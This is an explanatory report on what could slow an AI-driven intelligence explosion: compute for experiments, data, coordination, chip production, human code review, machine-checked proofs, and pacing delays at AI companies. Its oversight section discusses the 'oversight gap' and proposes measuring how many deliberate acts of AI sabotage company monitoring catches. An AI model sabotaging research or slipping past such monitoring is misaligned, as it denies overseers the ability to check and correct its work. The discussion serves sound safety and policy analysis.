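The data are too weak to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the second estimate mostly reflects changes in the number of staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make it badly wrong. The baseline estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of computing.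 With a different calculation, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

The assumed ratio also looks far too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6 percent of that spending went to the final training runs of released models. The figure was 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3 percent at its competitor Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

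So OpenAI spent about nine times as much on this other work as on final training, not a third as much. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and computing power to run AI researchers.

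### Algorithms that work best in large models

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

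The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it grew with scale. In small tests, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs, the older design they replaced. At a more demanding level of performance, they were 29 times as efficient. By extrapolation, an early transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM at the computing levels of 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gave another factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88 percent of the progress Gundlach and colleagues could explain, counting every doubling equally.

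If future algorithms are similar, a developer with a fixed number of chips would gain less from them and would also have trouble finding them. Suppose one idea doubles efficiency at every scale. Another multiplies efficiency by 0.8 in the smallest test, but that multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. Researchers who ran only the smallest test would choose the first idea, although the second would be better after two tenfold increases and 25 times as good as the first after six.

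Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models rely on a long extrapolation. They also included no innovations after 2023 and left out the reinforcement learning behind much recent progress.

If algorithms improve partly because training computing power grows, that dependence could still be enough to prevent runaway progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved half as fast if training computing power had stayed constant. That would halve the estimated returns to research. The central estimates for AI software range from 0.83 to 1.89, so halving them would put them all below 1, the threshold for runaway progress.

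### Getting more from each experiment

AI researchers would have a strong reason to economise on whatever was scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that they could design better experiments, make them smaller, stop unpromising ones early and speed up all the software involved. Tom Davidson, who wrote it, calculates how much faster progress could become with unlimited researchers and fixed computing power, if the two inputs have equal weight:

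| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

An elasticity of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, implies a maximum of about 6. Davidson finds any maximum below 10 implausible, partly because of what AI researchers told him they could do with abundant help, so he thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. He infers this range from an intuition about the maximum, so it isn't independent evidence about the elasticity.

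He also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the growth of training runs produced much of the measured progress. Developers with a fixed number of chips wouldn't have that help.

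Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite these bottlenecks, better software could have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training within a year, with no new hardware.

The best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested needed less than half the computing time of human experts to reach the same score, which is some direct evidence that automated researchers can economise on computing. But each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so the model saved time on the same hardware rather than reducing the number of chips needed. A researcher can learn more from ten experiments run in a row than from ten run at once, because each result can inform the next experiment.

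Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and the probability that better choice of experiments could sustain acceleration by itself rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive because it assumes their tasks represent frontier research. Tasks limited to 40 hours on one chip can't measure how well a model would spot an idea that helps only at a much larger scale.

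### Dividing the work among AI researchers

A developer with a million AI researchers also has to find a million different useful things for them to do. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team would. He thinks it implausible that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which economists' usual models assume despite allowing for some duplication. However many engineers joined a robot factory today, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

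In one model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. If the number of AI researchers grew tenfold a year while the number a developer could keep usefully busy only doubled, the second number would eventually limit research effort.

| Year | AI researchers | Number the developer can use | Number doing useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
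| Start | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

Useful work grows tenfold in the first year, fourfold in the second and twofold in the third. Progress could still accelerate if coordination improved faster than the technology the researchers were working on, but more slowly than the usual models predict. If coordination improved only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

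Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many AI researchers can work together, because they are easy to copy and brief. But copies share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Some computing also has to happen in sequence. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time for each new generation of models. A developer could avoid this wait by repeatedly training one model further, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

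Trammell proposes testing coordination by having larger and larger groups of AI agents work for a fixed time on the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

### Running out of data

The supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to a study that Chan and colleagues cite. Reinforcement learning gets around this in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. In biology, the answers may have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

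Better data may have contributed more to past progress than better model design. In an experiment published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague trained small models with various combinations of public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the gain from data came from selecting the best pages from similar collections of web text, and such gains can't continue indefinitely. Automated researchers could speed up this selection, though, because they can train small models on different datasets and compare the results. Selection may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

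Forethought expects two further problems after AI has automated its own research. Developers now improve their data using human experts and human-made software, but AI that surpassed the experts would have to create better examples itself. Automated researchers would also invent methods that nobody had written about, whereas today's models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. AI could write its own material about a new method, but that takes computing power.

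Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It also argues that these problems wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they would slow every step by about the same proportion. If three steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and data problems make each one 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each step still takes half as long as the one before. But if the problems got worse over time, leaving the first step unchanged, doubling the second and quadrupling the third, every step would take 12 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought has no measurements to show that data problems would slow each step equally.

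Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more sceptical in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that much of what AI researchers and engineers know is not written down. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such problems to delay an intelligence explosion by several years.

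Much of this argument implies that AI will take longer to master research, so it is weaker once AI can do all the thinking. It still applies to places such as chip factories, where AI companies have little data of their own. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. That assumes AI can already learn as efficiently as people do, and that employers are willing to share the recordings.

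### Chips, factories and laboratories

For a while, the leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it, since most AI computing power probably belongs to other users or serves other purposes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Once the leading companies can no longer expand their share, according to Epoch AI, the whole industry would have to add computing power faster, although it already invests nearly $1 trillion a year.

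Chip factories are another limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that AI chips used about 15 percent of factory capacity. From that level, output could double twice, but a third doubling would need more than the existing capacity. New factories take years to build, even if AI designs them instantly.

Laboratory work varies much more in how long it takes. Automated researchers could run many short experiments at once, but some results, like those of clinical trials, take years to appear. Testing whether a medicine slows ageing might take 60 years. They might find an early sign that reliably predicts the result, but someone would have to follow patients for long enough to confirm that it does.

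### Friction in the loop

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that many frictions will keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential. He writes that AI is good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many methods work together. In the later stages of training, he says, more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also expects extra agents to repeat each other's work. He thinks one researcher can direct three or four agents, but few can find enough work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could for 300 or 400. He expects people in AI companies to keep competing for expensive computing power.

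The first friction disappears if AI can do all the thinking, but the others could remain. Whether they stop acceleration depends on whether they grow. If each round of improvement would triple research output but friction wastes a third of it, output still doubles every round. If the wasted share rises from a third to a half and then to two-thirds, output grows by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1, so it stops growing in the third round. Lambert expects waste to rise with the number of agents, but he doesn't estimate how fast.

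He also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step forward, so METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is consistent with his forecast. The forecast would look wrong if progress kept speeding up after companies had made the easy improvements to their research.

### Three loops that could relieve the limits

Forethought analysed three feedback loops that could operate once AI fully automates the work in them. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and synthetic data. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that produce them.

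| Loop | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | – |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought started from past returns to research of about 5 and reduced them to 3, because thinking is only part of chip research. It doubled the figure to 6 because better chips can also train more capable AI, then cut it to 4 because improvements are getting harder to find. Several of these adjustments are rough guesses, but the final figure would have to fall by more than three quarters to drop below 1. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, so any improvement in their design would make growth accelerate.

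If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated would be 82.5 percent. Forethought's lower figure of 75 percent fits its view that both could fail for the same reason, for instance if extra intelligence were of little use in research.

These probabilities exclude regulation and any other human decision to slow down. They also don't cover how fast each loop would be at first. If chip production took four years to double and then three, it would be accelerating, but software researchers who were short of chips would still wait years for more. Software can improve much sooner, but Forethought considers that loop the least likely to accelerate by itself. The software loop could therefore stall for years before the chip loops provided enough computing power to restart it.

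Few of these delays have been measured, so the times in the last column are rough judgements. They assume that AI already does all the thinking.

| Limit | Evidence | Likely time to relief |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Whitfill and Wu get opposite results from two models; about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to work other than final training | Weeks or months through better experiments, a year or more through new chips |
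| Large-scale tests | Gundlach and colleagues trace 88% of the progress they can explain to algorithms that work better at scale | Years, unless AI learns to predict large-scale results from small tests |
| Coordination | Trammell has a theoretical argument but no measurements | A quick initial gain from copying, then unknown |
| Length of training runs | Runs can take three months or more | Months, if further training of existing models works well enough |
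| Data for AI research | Internet data is growing too slowly, but computers can check answers in mathematics and programming | Months |
| Data from other work | Reed expects long delays, and Forethought expects short ones | Four months at best, several years if employers won't share data or early attempts fail |
| Chip factories | AI chips used perhaps 15% of capacity in 2025 | Years |
| Slow biological experiments | Some effects take years to appear in patients | Years or decades |

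## Human review and approval as the step that remains

Even if automated researchers had all the chips, data and laboratories they needed, people could still hold them back by requiring human involvement before anyone uses a result. Someone might have to check that the result is correct, understand why it works, approve its use and answer for any harm it causes. Better machines could take over the checking and perhaps the understanding, but approval and responsibility stay with people for as long as laws, customers or company rules require it.

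By Amdahl's law, a fixed approval time takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps speed up. A week of approval adds about 4 percent to a product generation that takes six months, but it doubles the length of one that takes a week. A company that finds approval too slow can skip it, which it can't do with building a chip factory.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development already has a review step. Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits, then group them into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the project. Eventually someone packages the project as a release for users.

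Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI changed each stage. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of AI that completes lines of code, agents that a developer supervises and agents that work alone:

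| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks in the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. At that elasticity, if the two have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent.

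The figures are weaker evidence about review. The model assumes that AI's output is useless until a person has reviewed it, so a good fit can't show that the review was necessary. If every doubling counts equally, more than half of the drop occurs between lines of code and files, before a colleague would normally look at the work. Wordy AI code could explain much of that part of the drop. Commits per release also roughly doubled, so each release may contain more than before.

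### A company that stopped reviewing everything

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

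Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each person's output with the change among coworkers over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the doubling coincided with a company-wide rise that may have had other causes. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

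The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Converting the study's percentages into numbers shows what happened to human review, for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
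| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

Review slowed the company down for a while. Through 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took longer and longer, reaching at least 66 hours at the peak. That figure later fell, but only because more work went without careful review. For pull requests that got human comments, the figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

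The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the old review may also have added little.

Public AI projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the difference. For a group called "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

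AI can also help reviewers. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13 to 23 percent let it write review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that developers used AI in review partly because the volume of pull requests was growing.

### Whether review explains the missing output

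Demirer and colleagues studied data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps became more common in most of these marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. This is close to a test of whether reviewers are the only limit, because if they were, software that got past them should find users about as easily as before.

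These apps had already been published, so a queue for review can't explain why so few people used them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, the kind that matters most for AI research.

He and colleagues provide evidence against the simplest version of the low-value explanation, that developers reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. But nobody measured what the extra code achieved. Review was probably a limit at this company until managers relaxed it, while demand and quality look more important for the apps.

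Weak demand is less likely to hold back an AI company's research code, because the company uses the code itself. If a change makes training cheaper, the company can use it the same day. Review could therefore account for more of the delay than it does in an app store.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a computer can do all the checking. Mathematicians or AI systems write out every step of a proof in the programming language Lean, precisely enough for software to confirm that each one follows from the rules. Scientific American reported that such a check nearly guarantees that a proof is correct.

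On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges someone must walk along to get from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another. The original Hirsch conjecture was that the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved the original conjecture in 2010 with a solid that needed 5 percent more. The weaker, polynomial version allowed much longer walks, as long as their length stayed below some fixed polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the polynomial version.

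The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof within days. She explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but knew it had passed the proof checker Lean. A traditional review could have taken experts months.

Huiberts could also explain much of what the result meant without needing to know why the proof works. The simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, moves from corner to corner of such a solid, so the result means that its textbook form can't always be fast. She thought this would matter little in practice, because real programs use tricks that the textbook form leaves out. The smallest solid in the construction has so many dimensions that writing the number would take ten quintillion digits. Kalai reports that another mathematician, Jesús De Loera, is planning an online seminar to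 study the new results, so understanding them will take longer than checking them did.

Earlier in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Checking and explaining proofs is harder when results arrive in bulk. As of October 7, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 188 papers from one model in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related subjects. Some of the results had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of these could have problems.

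People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. After that check, another AI can build on the theorem even if no person ever understands it. Human understanding then limits what people learn from mathematics and how well they can direct it, but not necessarily how fast new theorems appear.

AI research has few results of this kind. A computer can confirm that a new training method raised a test score, but it can't prove that the resulting model will behave well in untested situations, because nobody has written an exact definition of behaving well. Automatic checking could therefore speed up work on capabilities while safety questions still needed human review.

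### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

A company that wants to keep human review needs to know whether it still works. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to review, or by leaving fewer people who know the code well. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed records of what they do, people can monitor them continuously, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it.

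Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, several of them about oversight. Companies could record:

- how much of their time researchers spend reviewing AI's work
- how AI takes part in major decisions, such as starting a large training run
- which actions AI may take without human approval
- how often AI's work turns out to have defects, at each level of review
- how many deliberate acts of sabotage the company's monitoring catches in a test

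Comparing defects at each level of review would be the most direct check on what happened at He and colleagues' company, where the count of completed pull requests looked excellent throughout. But if engineers send the riskiest changes to the strictest reviewers, those changes may have the most defects even when strict review works well. Assigning some changes to reviewers at random would solve this problem.

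These are proposals, and companies may not want to publish the results. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some of the figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

### Slowing down on purpose

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed that companies in general wait 60 to 90 days.

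Lifland (2026) explained in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project thought the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. The training delay could postpone new capabilities by much less than six weeks if researchers carried on with smaller experiments in the meantime.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the 14-day wait into the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days, while a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

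As a simplified example, suppose the first generation takes 180 days and each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 14-day wait for human approval, the old model does as much as the new one would have done in seven days, so each wait initially sets research back by seven days.

| Generation | Days it takes with no wait | Days it takes with a 14-day wait | Total delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
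| 1st | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 2nd | 90 | 97 | 7 |
| 3rd | 45 | 52 | 14 |
| 4th | 22.5 | 29.5 | 21 |
| 5th | 11.3 | 18.3 | 28 |
| 6th | 5.6 | 11.3 | 34 |

Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop." In this example, it prevents an infinite number of generations from fitting within 360 days, because no model can speed up research until it is two weeks old. But a two-week wait still allows a great deal of acceleration, as the time per generation falls from 180 days to 11.

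### What a delay buys and what it costs

The case for waiting is that some faults take time to find. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic's wait covers only capabilities research, so its safety researchers could use each new model during those two weeks, giving them a head start as well as extra time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which the length of the wait doesn't reflect.

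Others think the delays are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude during a period of rapid self-improvement. The six waits would add only 84 days, even if each one stopped capabilities research completely. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.

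A company that waits alone may also lose its lead. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Gould and Bostock's estimates are about right, a 14-day rule would use up a large part of such a lead, and a 60-day rule could use up all of it. A less careful company might then build the most advanced models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes this pressure and asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. A rule that applied to every company would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, if someone could enforce it.

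Review time also helps only if people use it to look for faults. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes a week, 20 of them seriously faulty, and its reviewers have 100 hours. If they spend three minutes on every change and catch a tenth of the faults, they find two. They could instead spend half an hour on each of the 200 riskiest changes. If those include half of the faulty changes and the reviewers catch 80 percent of them, they find eight. The second policy catches four times as many faults, though the company can no longer claim that a person approved everything.
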